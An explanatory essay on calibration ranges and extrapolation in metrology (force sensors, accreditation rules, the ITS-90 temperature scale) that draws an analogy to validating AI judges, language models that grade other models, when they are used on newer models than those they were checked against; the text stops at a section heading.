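# Calibration ranges and extrapolation rules for measuring instruments, and what they imply for AI judges

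## Calibration, calibrated range and extrapolation: the basic ideas

Calibration means finding out how an instrument's readings relate to known values. To calibrate a force sensor, a laboratory applies a series of known forces and records the reading at each one. It can then use the relation between force and reading to convert later readings into forces. The interval from the lowest to the highest known force is the sensor's calibrated range. Using the relation outside that range is extrapolation.

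Suppose a laboratory has calibrated a force sensor up to 1,500 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of 150 tonnes, and an engineer wants to use it in a press at 2,000 kN. The sensor is strong enough and gives a steady reading, but nobody has compared a reading that high with a known force. The engineer therefore has to assume that the relation between reading and force found below 1,500 kN continues above it.

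The other case is the AI judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other language models, called the judged models. Many developers use AI judges because human grading is slow and costly. Suppose a team checks its judge against human experts on answers from last year's models, finds that the two mostly agree, and uses the judge this year on newer and stronger models. The judge returns a grade for every new answer in the same format as before, but the team does not know whether experts would still mostly agree with those grades, because last year's check included no answers from the new models.

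Metrology, the science of measurement, has settled definitions and rules for the engineer's problem, but it is much less clear how much they help the team.

### The vocabulary in force

The standard definitions are in the third edition of OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), or VIM. OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is one of eight international bodies that maintain the VIM through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). In January 2026 the committee decided to send the final draft of a fourth edition to its member organisations for a six-month vote, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The same draft went to national standards bodies as ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), and its catalogue entry gives a voting period from 21 April to 14 July 2026 and the status "Not Published". The third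 edition appears to be still in force, since the committee's own page, BIPM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)*, also lists no later one.

### Calibration in two steps

OIML defines calibration as a two-step operation carried out under specified conditions. The first step relates known values to the instrument's readings, with uncertainty in both. The second step uses this information to establish a relation that converts a reading into a result.

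The known values come from measurement standards, which are objects or devices that realise a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty, such as a 1 kg mass with an uncertainty of 3 µg. For the force sensor, they would be weights or a reference machine. A technician applies a series of forces up to 1,500 kN and records the electrical signal at each. If x is the force and r the reading, the first step might yield a straight line, r = a + bx. The second step solves this for x, giving x = (r − a)/b. The fitted relation is called the calibration curve.

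OIML notes that many people think of the first step alone as calibration. A statement that an AI judge agrees with experts on 85% of answers belongs to that first step at most. The figure alone is not enough to convert the judge's pass rate for a new model into an estimate of the pass rate that experts would have given. According to the VIM, a calibration curve does not supply a measurement result either, because it carries no information about uncertainty.

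OIML defines the measurand as the quantity intended to be measured. In the VIM's example, someone wants to know the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C. The measured length is correct, but it belongs to a different measurand and needs a correction. For the force sensor, the measurand might be the force along the axis of the press, in which case a load that pushes at an angle will give a misleading reading. UKAS, which accredits laboratories in the United Kingdom, treats defining the measurand as the most important point. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024) puts the question "What exactly is it that I am trying to measure?" before the choice of a method.

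### Adjustment, verification and probability calibration

In everyday speech, calibrating an instrument often means changing it until it shows the right number. The VIM calls this adjustment. Setting the unloaded force sensor to zero is one example. An adjustment requires a calibration beforehand, to find out how far off the reading is, and usually another one afterwards. The equivalent for a judge is rewriting its instructions until its grades match the experts' grades more closely. The earlier comparison with experts then applies only to the old instructions.

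Verification is a check against a requirement. If a customer needs a sensor that stays within 0.5% of the true force, a laboratory can verify whether it does. A team that accepts a judge because it agrees with experts at least 80% of the time has also done a verification. The VIM defines validation as verification where the requirement is adequate for the intended use. OIML gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. This is a separate validation, even though the quantity is the same and only the material changes. Moving a judge from one generation of models to the next seems to be a similar step.

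Machine-learning researchers mostly use "calibration" to describe a property of stated probabilities, whereas in metrology it is something a laboratory does. A forecaster has good probability calibration if, among all the events given a probability of 0.8, about 80% happen. The difference matters when an error is constant. A force sensor that reads 20 kN too high everywhere is usable once the laboratory has calibrated it, because the curve removes the offset, but a forecaster who is 20 percentage points too confident everywhere has poor probability calibration, however regular the error. Both senses apply to a judge that attaches a probability to each verdict. To aim for good probability calibration, a researcher can calibrate the judge in the metrological sense by treating its stated probability as a reading, comparing it with how often the verdict was right, and fitting a curve.

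### Range, interpolation and extrapolation

The VIM defines an instrument's measuring interval as the set of values that it can measure with a specified instrumental uncertainty under defined conditions. The calibrated range runs from the lowest to the highest calibration point and may differ from the measuring interval. For example, a manufacturer may specify a force sensor for loads up to 2,000 kN, but if the laboratory's machine stops at 1,500 kN, so does the calibrated range. The display may still show numbers beyond both limits. Practitioners use the terms "calibrated range", "interpolation" and "extrapolation", but none of them has an entry in the contents list of JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, an online version of the third edition.

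A calibrated range applies only under certain conditions. An influence quantity does not affect the quantity being measured but changes the relation between the reading and the result. Temperature is an example for a force sensor, because the same 1,000 kN can produce a slightly different signal on a hot day. A sensor calibrated at 20 °C and used at 45 °C can therefore be outside its calibrated conditions even when the force is well inside the range.

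Interpolation means using the curve between calibration points. UKAS gives the example of a thermometer with calibration data at 15, 20 and 25 °C in a room at 23 °C. The user estimates the error and uncertainty at 23 °C from the values at the neighbouring points, then adds an allowance because the interpolation method may be slightly wrong. For the force sensor, a reading between the points at, say, 900 and 1,200 kN needs the same treatment.

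So interpolation also involves an assumption about the curve. Extrapolation is worse because there are data on only one side. Suppose the laboratory draws a straight line through its points at 0 and 1,500 kN, but the sensor's true response is a very shallow parabola, so the line is wrong by 1 kN in the middle of the range. The error at a force x is then proportional to x(1,500 − x). Above 1,500 kN the error is in the opposite direction, and it reaches about 1.8 kN at 2,000 kN and 8 kN at 3,000 kN. One more calibration point at 750 kN would reveal the bend, but no number of extra points below 1,500 kN can establish that the response keeps the same shape above it. Error that comes from the wrong form of curve, rather than from scatter in the readings, is called model inadequacy.

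### Uncertainty and traceability

Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. Expressed as a standard deviation, it is called the standard uncertainty. Multiplying the combined standard uncertainty by a factor larger than one gives the expanded uncertainty. The usual factor is two, which covers about 95% of cases if the errors follow a normal distribution. With this factor, a force of 1,200 kN with a standard uncertainty of 1 kN would be reported as 1,200 ± 2 kN.

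In UKAS's thermometer example, five readings of 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C have a mean of 23.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.29 °C. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five gives 0.13 °C, the standard uncertainty of the mean from scatter alone. A display that changes in steps of 0.1 °C adds a rounding error of up to 0.05 °C either way, equivalent to a standard uncertainty of about 0.03 °C. Independent components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is still 0.13 °C. This total leaves out the uncertainty of the thermometer's calibration, its probable drift since then, and any effect from the warmth of the user's hand. Taking more readings reduces only the uncertainty from scatter. Likewise, a hundred repeated readings from the force sensor at 2,000 kN could agree closely and all be wrong by the same amount.

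A measurement result is metrologically traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Each calibration adds uncertainty. The engineer's 1,200 kN result traces back to the laboratory's reference machine, then to a national standard, and finally to the definition of the unit. Traceability is a property of the result, not the instrument, and OIML warns that it does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough or that there are no mistakes. At 2,000 kN, the last link, from the laboratory's machine to the sensor, is an assumption about the curve instead of a comparison.

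### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a language model given the fixed task of grading a model's output. A program assembles a prompt that contains the question, the output to be graded, and grading instructions. The instructions usually include a rubric that lists criteria such as factual accuracy or completeness, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge then generates text, often reasoning followed by a grade in a set format, and the program extracts the grade.

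That grade can be a score, such as a number from one to ten, or a verdict, such as pass or fail. In pairwise grading, the prompt contains two outputs and the judge picks the better one. Researchers average the results over many outputs and report a mean score, pass rate or win rate for each judged model. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the same prompt can produce different grades on different runs, much as repeated thermometer readings differ slightly. In pairwise grading, the order of the two outputs can also change the choice.

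The instrument therefore includes more than the model. Changing the rubric or the method of extracting the grade makes a different judge. So does an update to the model by the company that hosts it, which the team may not notice.

### The judge as an instrument

The parallel can be set out term by term.

| Term | Force sensor | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Sensor and its electronics | Model, prompt, rubric and settings |
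| Item measured | Load in the press | One output, or a judged model's outputs as a group |
| Measurand | Force along the axis | Quality under the rubric, or the share of outputs that experts would pass |
| Reading | Electrical signal | Score, verdict or pairwise choice |
| Standard | Weights or a reference machine | Reference labels, usually from human experts |
| Calibration curve | From signal to force | From the judge's grades to the experts' |
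| Influence quantity | Temperature | Answer length, order of the two outputs |
| Calibrated range | 0 to 1,500 kN | Models and tasks in the labelled sample |

Some rows of the table fit better than others. A score from one to ten most resembles what OIML calls an ordinal quantity, like Rockwell hardness or a patient's pain on a scale from zero to five. Such values have an order, but the differences between them have no physical meaning, which makes a mean score hard to interpret. If the judge only sorts outputs into kinds, say by type of error, the kind is a nominal property, and measurement does not apply to nominal properties under the third edition of the VIM. According to the JCGM minutes, the drafters of the fourth edition had a mandate to expand the treatment of these properties. Pass rates fit better because measurement in the VIM includes counting. The share of a model's outputs that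 experts would pass is therefore an ordinary quantity, and the judge's own pass rate can serve as a reading of it.

Answer length can be part of the measurand or an influence quantity, depending on the rubric. In one of OIML's examples, a micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity when someone measures a rod, but the rod's temperature may be part of the measurand's definition. Similarly, length is part of what the judge should measure if the rubric rewards brevity, but it is an influence quantity if the rubric does not mention it and longer answers still get higher grades. A vague rubric leaves this open, which leads to what the VIM calls definitional uncertainty. This comes from the limited detail in a measurand's definition, and even a better instrument cannot reduce the measurement uncertainty below it.

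The vocabulary of calibration can be applied to judges, but it is still a hypothesis that judges behave like instruments. Researchers can test part of it by checking whether the relation between a judge's grades and the experts' grades, once established on some models, holds for others. There is a physical reason to expect a force sensor's calibration to carry over in a similar way, since metal under load deforms smoothly and engineers know roughly where that stops. Nobody has a comparable law for how a language model's grades depend on the strength of the model it is grading. If the judge's errors on newer models prove small or at least predictable, a calibrated range could mean much the same for a judge as it does for a sensor. If they are large and differ from one judged model to the next, the range would cover only the models already checked.

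## How an instrument's calibrated range is recorded

A laboratory fixes the ends of a calibrated range when it chooses the calibration points. It reports the results at those points on a calibration certificate for the instrument's owner. An accredited laboratory also has a scope of accreditation, a published list of the ranges and uncertainties it can offer. The rules for certificates and scopes build on the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, whose current edition is ISO (2017).

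### Choosing the calibration points

A force sensor can give any reading from zero to its maximum, but a laboratory has time to test only a few. Phillips, Estler and colleagues (2001) write in *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* that estimating the errors between the tested values takes engineering judgement. They would leave that judgement to the bodies that write performance tests for each type of instrument.

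For force sensors, one such body is the American standards organisation ASTM, which publishes the standard E74. *The ASTM E74 Lower Limit Factor*, from the force-calibration company Morehouse, gives a minimum of 30 force applications, which a laboratory can reach with ten force levels at each of three sensor positions. For the 1,500 kN sensor, the levels might be 150, 300, 450 kN and so on up to 1,500 kN. The laboratory then fits a curve through the 30 results. Laboratories calibrate other instruments at fewer points. In worked examples from UKAS's guide to uncertainty, a temperature probe is calibrated at five points between about 0 and 40 °C, and a voltmeter once at each 0.1 V step from zero to 1 V, in both polarities.

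Some instruments have calibration points but no range. ASTM (2018) uses the term "continuous-reading" for instruments whose characteristics permit interpolation between the calibrated forces. Morehouse's *Specific Force Measuring Instruments* describes a different class, which includes elastic rings read with a dial indicator. The gearing of the dial often makes the response so uneven that an equation cannot reliably predict it between the points. Users may therefore take readings only at the forces the laboratory applied. If it applied 50 and 100 kN, the calibration supports neither a reading at 75 kN nor one at 150 kN.

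### The calibration certificate

The *Calibration Certificate Review Checklist* (2019) from NIST, the US national metrology institute, lists what ISO/IEC 17025 requires on a certificate. The laboratory must identify the instrument and the method, including any departures from the method, and give the dates of the calibration and the certificate. It must report the results with their units and uncertainty, the conditions that influenced them, and how they are traceable. If it adjusted or repaired the instrument, it must give results from before and after. It must also state that the results relate only to the items it calibrated, so a certificate for one force sensor does not cover another of the same model.

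An instrument's owner has to infer its calibrated range from the lowest and highest points in the table of results, because the checklist does not include the range.

ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, sets more detailed rules on uncertainty (ILAC, 2020). (Global ACI, a new organisation, took over its role in January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global ACI*.) The laboratory should report each result as a value plus or minus its expanded uncertainty, and must state the coverage factor. The uncertainty includes short-term effects during the calibration and contributions from the customer's device, such as a coarse display. It normally excludes effects the laboratory cannot know, such as that of transport on the instrument.

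The uncertainty on the certificate is therefore usually smaller than the uncertainty in use. In UKAS's example, the calibration of the temperature probe has an expanded uncertainty of 0.084 °C. When the laboratory attaches the probe to the outside of a vessel to measure the temperature of the gas inside, the expanded uncertainty of the result is 0.17 °C. The largest new contribution is a possible difference of up to 0.1 °C between the probe and the gas.

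### The scope of accreditation

A laboratory's scope of accreditation depends on the calibration certificates of its reference equipment. The *Specific Accreditation Criteria* (2018) of NATA, Australia's accreditation body, required laboratories to have this equipment calibrated over the whole range of their accreditation and normally did not allow extrapolation at either end.

Each entry in a scope is a calibration and measurement capability, or CMC. Under ILAC's policy, it must give the measurand, the method and type of instrument, the range, the uncertainty, and any other parameter that matters, such as the frequency of a voltage. The uncertainty in a CMC is the smallest that the laboratory can achieve for customers under normal conditions when calibrating the best available device of that type. An accredited laboratory may not report a smaller uncertainty on a certificate, and it often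 reports a larger one because the customer's device is not as good.

UKAS calls its published scopes schedules. The *Schedule of Accreditation* (2024) for Starna Scientific, an English company that produces reference materials for optical instruments, has four columns: measured quantity, range, expanded uncertainty and remarks. One entry is for sealed cells containing a liquid called Starna Green. The measured quantity is absorbance, which describes how much light a sample blocks. A sample with an absorbance of 1 lets through 10% of the light, 2 lets through 1%, and 3 lets through 0.1%. The entry applies at wavelengths of 258, 415 and 630 nanometres, and the remarks column gives the method as comparison against reference standards. The entry divides the range into five parts.

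| Absorbance | Expanded uncertainty (k = 2) |
|---|---|
| 0.0 to 1.2 | 0.0065 |
| 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.0065 |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 0.0097 |
| 2.2 to 2.7 | 0.0097 |
| 2.7 to 3.0 | 0.0353 |

The "k = 2" is the coverage factor. If a customer sends in a cell with an absorbance of about 2.0 at 415 nanometres, the third row applies, and Starna may not report an uncertainty below 0.0097. The entry does not cover the same cell at 500 nanometres, or a darker cell with an absorbance of 3.2. The uncertainty in the last row is more than five times that in the first, presumably because so little light reaches the detector.

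An absorbance of exactly 2.7 falls in two rows with very different uncertainties. UKAS's *Schedules of accreditation for calibration laboratories* (2023) allows rows to share an end point where an instrument switches internal ranges, because nobody knows exactly where the switch occurs. The laboratory's records should show which range it used.

UKAS does not permit open intervals such as "> x" in a CMC, but the last line for glass filters in Starna's schedule gives the range as "> 2.7". A reader can only guess the upper limit from earlier lines, which list individual filters with absorbances up to 4.0. Some fluorescence entries give only a maximum uncertainty, such as "≤ 40%", although ILAC treats "less than" statements of uncertainty as incorrect. This is only one schedule, but it shows that an official document can leave a range open.

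The schedule also allows Starna to calibrate similar products or follow procedures that are not on the list, as long as it introduces no new principle of measurement and stays within the listed boundaries.

### One uncertainty for a whole range

ILAC allows a laboratory to state a single uncertainty for a whole range if the figure is valid throughout. The laboratory can also give the uncertainty as a function of the measured value, a table, a graph, or a pair of uncertainties with linear interpolation between them. One figure is often not enough. In a sample entry for alternating voltage in UKAS's guidance, the uncertainty is 0.014% of the value for 33 to 100 millivolts at 100 hertz to 30 kilohertz, but 0.70% for 1 to 3.3 millivolts at 500 kilohertz to 1 megahertz. A single figure of 0.70% would be safe throughout, but 50 times too large for the first of these ranges.

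The uncertainty can also change because the calibration method changes. NIST produces forces of up to about 4.4 meganewtons with hanging weights, at a relative standard uncertainty of 0.0005%. For larger forces, up to 53 meganewtons, it compares the customer's sensor with its own sensors in a testing machine, and the uncertainty rises to about 0.01%.

The GUM, the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, covers a single result or a set of results. Kessel, Kacker and Sommer (2010), in *Uncertainty Budgeting for Range Calibration*, argue that laboratories need a procedure valid for the whole range, because modern instruments work over a wide range of values, and that the procedure should also cover later measurements with the calibrated instrument.

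UKAS explains one way to do this with the voltmeter. The laboratory sorts the sources of uncertainty into two groups. Some grow in proportion to the voltage, such as the specified error of the reference source. Others stay the same at any voltage, such as rounding in the display and small voltages generated in the connecting leads. The laboratory evaluates each group separately, and gets an expanded uncertainty of 11 microvolts (µV) per volt for the first and 2.9 µV for the second. The uncertainty at a voltage V, in volts, is then

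U(V) = √[(11 × V)² + 2.9²] µV.

This gives 2.9 µV at zero, 6.2 µV at 0.5 V and 11.4 µV at 1 V. UKAS notes that people have sometimes simply added the two parts, which would give 8.4 µV at 0.5 V. That is wrong unless the two kinds of error are fully correlated, which is unusual.

The formula has no allowance for the voltmeter's own error at voltages between the 0.1 V steps, though the temperature probe example does include one. The laboratory fits a straight line to the errors at the five points and finds that the probe reads too high by 0.419 °C plus 0.00055 °C for each degree on the display. The point furthest from the line is 0.012 °C away, and the laboratory treats any error up to that size as equally likely when someone uses the line.

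Laboratories have traditionally calibrated ranges by regression, fitting a curve and deriving the uncertainty from the fit. Kessel and colleagues see weaknesses in this and propose an alternative. An error that is the same at every point does not add to the scatter around the curve, so UKAS's example lists the reference thermometer's uncertainty as a separate contribution.

### Why a range has a lower end

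The voltmeter's uncertainty hardly changes below about 0.1 V, so it becomes a larger share of the reading as the voltage falls. At 0.01 V it is 0.029% of the reading, about 25 times the share at 1 V. UKAS does not accept a percentage alone as the uncertainty for a range that includes zero, because it would imply no uncertainty at zero.

E74 turns this into a rule for force sensors. The laboratory calculates the standard deviation of the readings around the fitted curve, multiplies it by 2.4 and converts the result to a force, called the lower limit factor. If this is smaller than the instrument's resolution, the laboratory uses the resolution instead. According to Morehouse's *ASTM E74 Calibration Procedure Simplified*, the range starts at 400 times the lower limit factor for Class A and 2,000 times for Class AA, the stricter of the two accuracy classes. These multiples keep the error at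 the bottom of the range to 1/400 (0.25%) of the force for Class A and 1/2,000 (0.05%) for Class AA, the limits given in Morehouse's *Lower Limit Factor*. Morehouse's *ASTM E74 Primary, Secondary and Working Standards Explained* adds that a Class AA range cannot start below the lowest non-zero force that the laboratory applied.

Suppose the 1,500 kN sensor has a standard deviation of 0.2 kN around its curve. The lower limit factor is then 0.48 kN, so the Class A range starts at 192 kN and the Class AA range at 960 kN. The same calibration therefore covers a force of 500 kN for Class A but not for Class AA. The lower end of the range depends on how much error the user can accept. An earlier edition of the standard, ASTM (2013), defined the loading range as the forces for which the lower limit factor is smaller than the error allowed in the application.

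*How Low Can my Load Cell Go* (2024) examines the use of force sensors down to 2% of their capacity, which is 30 kN for a capacity of 1,500 kN. An error of 0.48 kN is 1.6% of the force at 30 kN, compared with 0.03% at full load. According to the article, the largest contributions to measurement uncertainty often come from the instrument's resolution and stability, the lower limit factor and the uncertainty of the reference standard.

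The lower limit excludes 170 kN because the error there, which the laboratory knows roughly, is too large for Class A, while the upper limit excludes 2,000 kN because the laboratory does not know how large the error is at that force.

### Conditions and time

According to Phillips and colleagues, a calibration certificate must state the conditions under which its results are valid. These "calibration validity conditions" include a value or range of values for every significant influence quantity, and they can differ from the laboratory's conditions during calibration. For example, NIST's results for a gauge block, a block of accurately known length, are valid only at exactly 20 °C. No laboratory can hold a block at exactly that temperature, so NIST includes the deviation in the uncertainty. For a voltmeter used in a factory, a laboratory may instead give an uncertainty that holds over a range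 of room temperatures, so the user doesn't have to calculate a new one for each measurement.

A range can have more than one dimension. A sample entry for flowmeters in UKAS's guidance covers flows from 20 to 1,000 litres per second at temperatures from 0 to 30 °C. Calibration can also be limited to one kind of object. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a micrometer calibrated on flat blocks. It is not calibrated for measuring balls, because the flatness of its jaws affects the result for a ball and the blocks did not test this. An AI judge checked only on short answers may have a similar limitation.

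Outside the validity conditions, the user has to calculate a new uncertainty, which will be larger. Phillips and colleagues think this may be easy when moving from steel parts to aluminium ones, since the properties of both metals are well known. The calculation can be very difficult if the instrument depends on its environment in a complex way.

A calibration also becomes less reliable over time. The certificate carries a date, but according to NIST's checklist, the laboratory may print a recalibration interval on it only if the customer agrees or the law requires one. The owner usually has to decide, and the best evidence is the instrument's own history. In UKAS's example, a temperature probe changed by 0.004, 0.007 and 0.003 °C between successive calibrations. The laboratory compares the latest change with the average size of the three and uses the larger figure, 0.0047 °C, as the limit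 for drift until the next calibration. This history is a poor guide if the owner waits three times as long as usual to recalibrate. NATA asked laboratories to compare the latest results for their reference equipment with at least two earlier sets, where available. ISO's *Quality management* (2026), a standard for managing measurements within organisations, includes guidance on choosing the interval. Some events make recalibration necessary sooner. For example, Morehouse advises recalibrating any force sensor after a modification or repair, whatever the date on the certificate.

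### Checking whether a reading is inside the range

A user cannot answer this question from the certificate alone, because the answer also depends on the later measurement and on what has happened to the instrument since its calibration.

| Fact | Where the user finds it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the instrument | Certificate, compared with the serial number |
| Measurand, method and kind of object measured | Certificate |
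| Lowest and highest calibration points | Table of results on the certificate |
| Whether interpolation between the points is possible | Type of instrument, or a fitted curve on the certificate |
| Uncertainty at the value of the reading | Table of results or a formula on the certificate |
| Largest acceptable error, which sets the lower end | The user's own requirements |
| Conditions under which the calibration is valid | Certificate |
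| Conditions during the reading | The user's own measurements |
| Date of calibration and likely drift since then | Current and earlier certificates |
| Any repair, modification or adjustment since then | The owner's records |

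## Why accreditation rules restrict extrapolation

When an accreditation body approves a range, customers can assume the laboratory is competent across all of it. Australia's NATA will not give this assurance for values beyond the laboratory's calibration points. Under clause 6.4.7 of its *ISO/IEC 17025 Standard Application Document* (2024), accreditation "cannot be given for extremes of the test or measurement range" that depend on extrapolation past the lowest or highest calibration point. If a laboratory has calibrated its force sensor at ten forces from 150 to 1,500 kN, NATA can accredit it for that range at most.

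The clause applies to both testing and calibration laboratories. It has no exceptions, whereas NATA's 2018 criteria only "normally" ruled out extrapolation.

### Whose rule it is

ISO/IEC 17025 itself has no rule restricting extrapolation. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause, and none of them mentions extrapolation. The closest text is a note that lists "measurement range" among the characteristics a laboratory can assess when it validates a method. Another clause requires the laboratory to document its "range of laboratory activities", but this means a list of services rather than an interval of values.

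The standard requires a laboratory to validate methods it uses outside their intended scope, account for every significant source of uncertainty, and maintain an unbroken chain of calibrations. A laboratory could try to meet these requirements at 2,000 kN with a good physical argument and a larger uncertainty, but NATA's clause rules this out for accredited work.

Not every accreditation body has such a clause. IAS (2020), a US body's policy, requires testing laboratories to use traceable calibrations and evaluate their uncertainty, but it does not mention extrapolation.

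The rules for measuring drugs in blood samples are closer to NATA's. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), a guideline adopted by drug regulators in several regions, sets the ends of a method's range at the lowest and highest calibration standards. FDA's *Bioanalytical Method Validation* (2018) recommends that laboratories report concentrations below the range only as below the limit, and that for concentrations above it they either dilute the sample and analyse it again or extend the calibration curve and repeat the validation. Neither document includes extrapolation as an option for samples outside the range.

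In a discussion on the PharmPK mailing list, two specialists, Tarnowski and Tata, both rejected extrapolation for submissions to regulators. Tarnowski argued that nobody has evidence of whether, or how much, the curve bends above the highest standard. Tata would still let a researcher extrapolate when building a model to understand the data. ICH similarly lets companies decide how much validation they need for studies that regulators will not use.

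### What a laboratory may still report

NATA's clause restricts only accreditation, so a laboratory can still take a reading at 2,000 kN and give the customer the result. If the result appears in a report that also covers accredited work, clause 7.8.1.2 requires a note that NATA accreditation does not cover the service. The customer learns from this note that the result is outside the accreditation, but not that the laboratory extrapolated, or how far. ISO/IEC 17025 partly makes up for this by requiring reports to include the information customers need to interpret the results.

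The outright prohibitions are narrower. According to IECEx's text of the standard, a laboratory may not claim conformity for activities that are not on its documented list. It must also take an overloaded instrument out of service until it has verified that the instrument works correctly. If 2,000 kN were more than the sensor could safely bear, a single reading at that force would cast doubt on later readings at 500 kN too.

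A laboratory may also have to withdraw results. NATA's *Meeting test method requirements for equipment out of calibration* discusses a force sensor that a laboratory had calibrated from 5 to 50 kN but also used at forces down to 0.5 kN in soil-strength tests. A new calibration of the lower range determines what happens to the reports.

| Earlier calibration of the lower range | New calibration of the lower range | Reports already issued |
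|---|---|---|
| Yes | Meets requirements | Most likely satisfactory |
| No | Meets requirements | Laboratory amends them to state the problem and reissues them |
| Yes or no | Does not meet requirements | Laboratory withdraws those that used the lower range |

In the second row, the new calibration suggests that the readings were good enough all along. The laboratory still has to correct its reports, because it had no evidence of this when it issued them.

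### The argument for the restriction

NATA gives no reasons for its clause, but the force sensor illustrates why an accreditation body should not vouch for an extrapolated reading. The calibration points up to 1,500 kN do not determine the curve above that force. New physical effects can begin there, such as saturation, in which the signal stops rising in step with the force. No calibration links a reading at 2,000 kN to a reference, and a customer who sees "2,000 kN" in a report cannot tell any of this from the number.

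The statement about the curve is mathematically correct, as the earlier shallow parabola example showed. But a close fit can hide an error even inside the calibrated range. Medina (2017), in *Validity of Extrapolation Based on Polynomial Approximations*, describes a 2,000 kN sensor with separate calibrations up to 25, 30, 50 and 75% of its capacity. A smooth curve fitted each set of points well, yet at 600 kN the reading in the 50% calibration was about 10% higher than in the 30% and 75% calibrations. Medina concludes that something was wrong with the 50% data. A laboratory with only this calibration would have seen nothing unusual and would have extrapolated the error to 2,000 kN.

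But the statement assumes that the laboratory knows only its calibration points. Medina allows extrapolation with a polynomial (a sum of powers of the force) if the sensor's working principle ensures that a polynomial describes the full range. The laboratory has to know this from the physics of the sensor.

New effects can appear outside the calibrated range, and they can be worse than a bend in the curve. A ligand-binding assay measures a drug through the signal it produces when it binds to antibodies or similar molecules. In some of these assays, a very high drug concentration suppresses the signal (the hook effect). In a common design, a drug molecule gives a signal only if two antibodies bind to it at once. When there are too many drug molecules, the two antibodies tend to bind to different ones. A sample far above the range can then give the same reading as a sample inside it, and the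 laboratory has no reason to suspect an error.

The likelihood of a new effect depends on the instrument and the distance from the last calibration point. A force sensor with a capacity of 2,000 kN, calibrated up to 1,500 kN, probably behaves much the same at 1,510 kN as at 1,500 kN. NATA's clause applies equally to readings at 1,510 kN and 2,000 kN.

The lack of traceability beyond the calibrated range is mostly the problem of the unknown curve again, not a separate reason for the rule. The chain of calibrations includes no comparison at 2,000 kN, but it also includes none at 1,000 kN if the nearest calibration points are 900 and 1,050 kN. The laboratory relies on its curve in both cases. Accreditation bodies accept the result at 1,000 kN, and they can do so because calibration points on both sides limit how wrong a smooth curve is likely to be.

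A customer can't see the gap from the number alone. The laboratory can address this by labeling the result, or by reporting a larger uncertainty if it can estimate one, so the problem is more a reason for disclosure than for a ban. But it may explain why NATA is stricter about accreditation than about reporting. Customers use a scope of accreditation so that they don't have to study the calibration behind every result, and they would have to if scopes included extrapolated values.

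These points show that a laboratory needs some evidence about the curve beyond its calibration points before anyone should vouch for an extrapolated result, but not that such evidence is impossible to get. NATA's clause is stricter than these points justify, presumably because an assessor can easily check a fixed limit but would find it hard to judge a physical argument for every instrument.

### The temperature scale above the silver point

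The International Temperature Scale of 1990, or ITS-90, is the agreed procedure laboratories use to assign temperatures. Over most of its range it works by interpolation. From about 14 K up to the freezing point of silver, at 1,234.93 K (961.78 °C), laboratories calibrate platinum thermometers at fixed points, the temperatures at which pure substances reproducibly freeze, melt or otherwise change state. They then use a specified curve to assign temperatures between those points.

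Above the silver point, laboratories use a radiation thermometer, which measures the light from a hot object in a narrow band of wavelengths. They calibrate it at a single fixed point, the freezing point of silver, gold or copper, and rely on Planck's radiation law for all higher temperatures. Yoon, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Guide to the Realization of the ITS-90*, give the relation as

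L(T) / L(T_X) = [exp(c₂ / λT_X) − 1] / [exp(c₂ / λT) − 1].

Here L is the brightness of an ideal radiator at wavelength λ, T is the unknown temperature, T_X is the temperature of the fixed point, and c₂ is a constant, 0.014388 metre-kelvins. At a wavelength of 650 nanometres, for example, an object at twice the temperature of freezing silver is about 7,800 times as bright. A laboratory that measures this ratio assigns the object a temperature of about 2,470 K, although its hottest reference was at 1,235 K. Read literally, NATA's clause would seem to rule out accreditation for such a result.

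This is a definition, so temperatures on the scale cannot themselves be wrong. But it is also an extrapolation, because the scale's designers wanted it to agree as closely as possible with thermodynamic temperature, the quantity that appears in the laws of physics. If Planck's law failed at 2,470 K, the scale would give the wrong thermodynamic temperature, just as a force sensor's curve can give the wrong force.

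The extrapolation is acceptable because the shape of the curve comes from Planck's law rather than from coefficients the laboratory fitted. The laboratory uses the fixed point only to set the curve's level. Planck's law follows from quantum physics, and physicists have tested it for more than a century with many kinds of instrument. The law also determines how errors grow. According to Yoon and colleagues, an error in the temperature of the fixed point increases with the square of the temperature ratio, so an error of 0.01 K at the silver point becomes 0.04 K at 2,470 K.

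However, Planck's law describes only the light, and the calculation also requires the detector's signal to be proportional to the light it receives. Real detectors depart slightly from this. For silicon detectors, Yoon and colleagues report that laboratories can correct the departure to within 2 parts in 10,000 over a limited range of currents and wavelengths, but that uncorrected errors can be about twenty times as large. The laboratory therefore has to measure the departure, most commonly with two lamps. It records the signal from each lamp alone and then from both together. If the detector is linear, the separate signals add up to the joint one. Above about 2,000 K, the light may be too strong, and the laboratory may have to put a filter in front of the detector. It must then measure how much light the filter lets through under the same conditions.

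So the laboratory uses a law to extrapolate in temperature, but takes measurements for the detector because it has no such law there. Extrapolating a force sensor's fitted polynomial is harder to justify, because the polynomial's coefficients come from the calibration itself. Extrapolating an AI judge's curve is harder still to justify, because no established theory supports even the curve's general form.

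ICH's guideline contains a more modest example of the same principle. Laboratories that store blood samples in a freezer have to show that the drug does not break down there. For chemical drugs, ICH lets them test at −20 °C and extrapolate to −70 or −80 °C, presumably because the reactions that destroy such drugs are slower in the cold. For biological drugs such as proteins, it describes tests at both temperatures, after which laboratories can skip the temperatures in between. Reaction speed is a less reliable guide for proteins because freezing can damage them in other ways.

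### Diluting a sample into range

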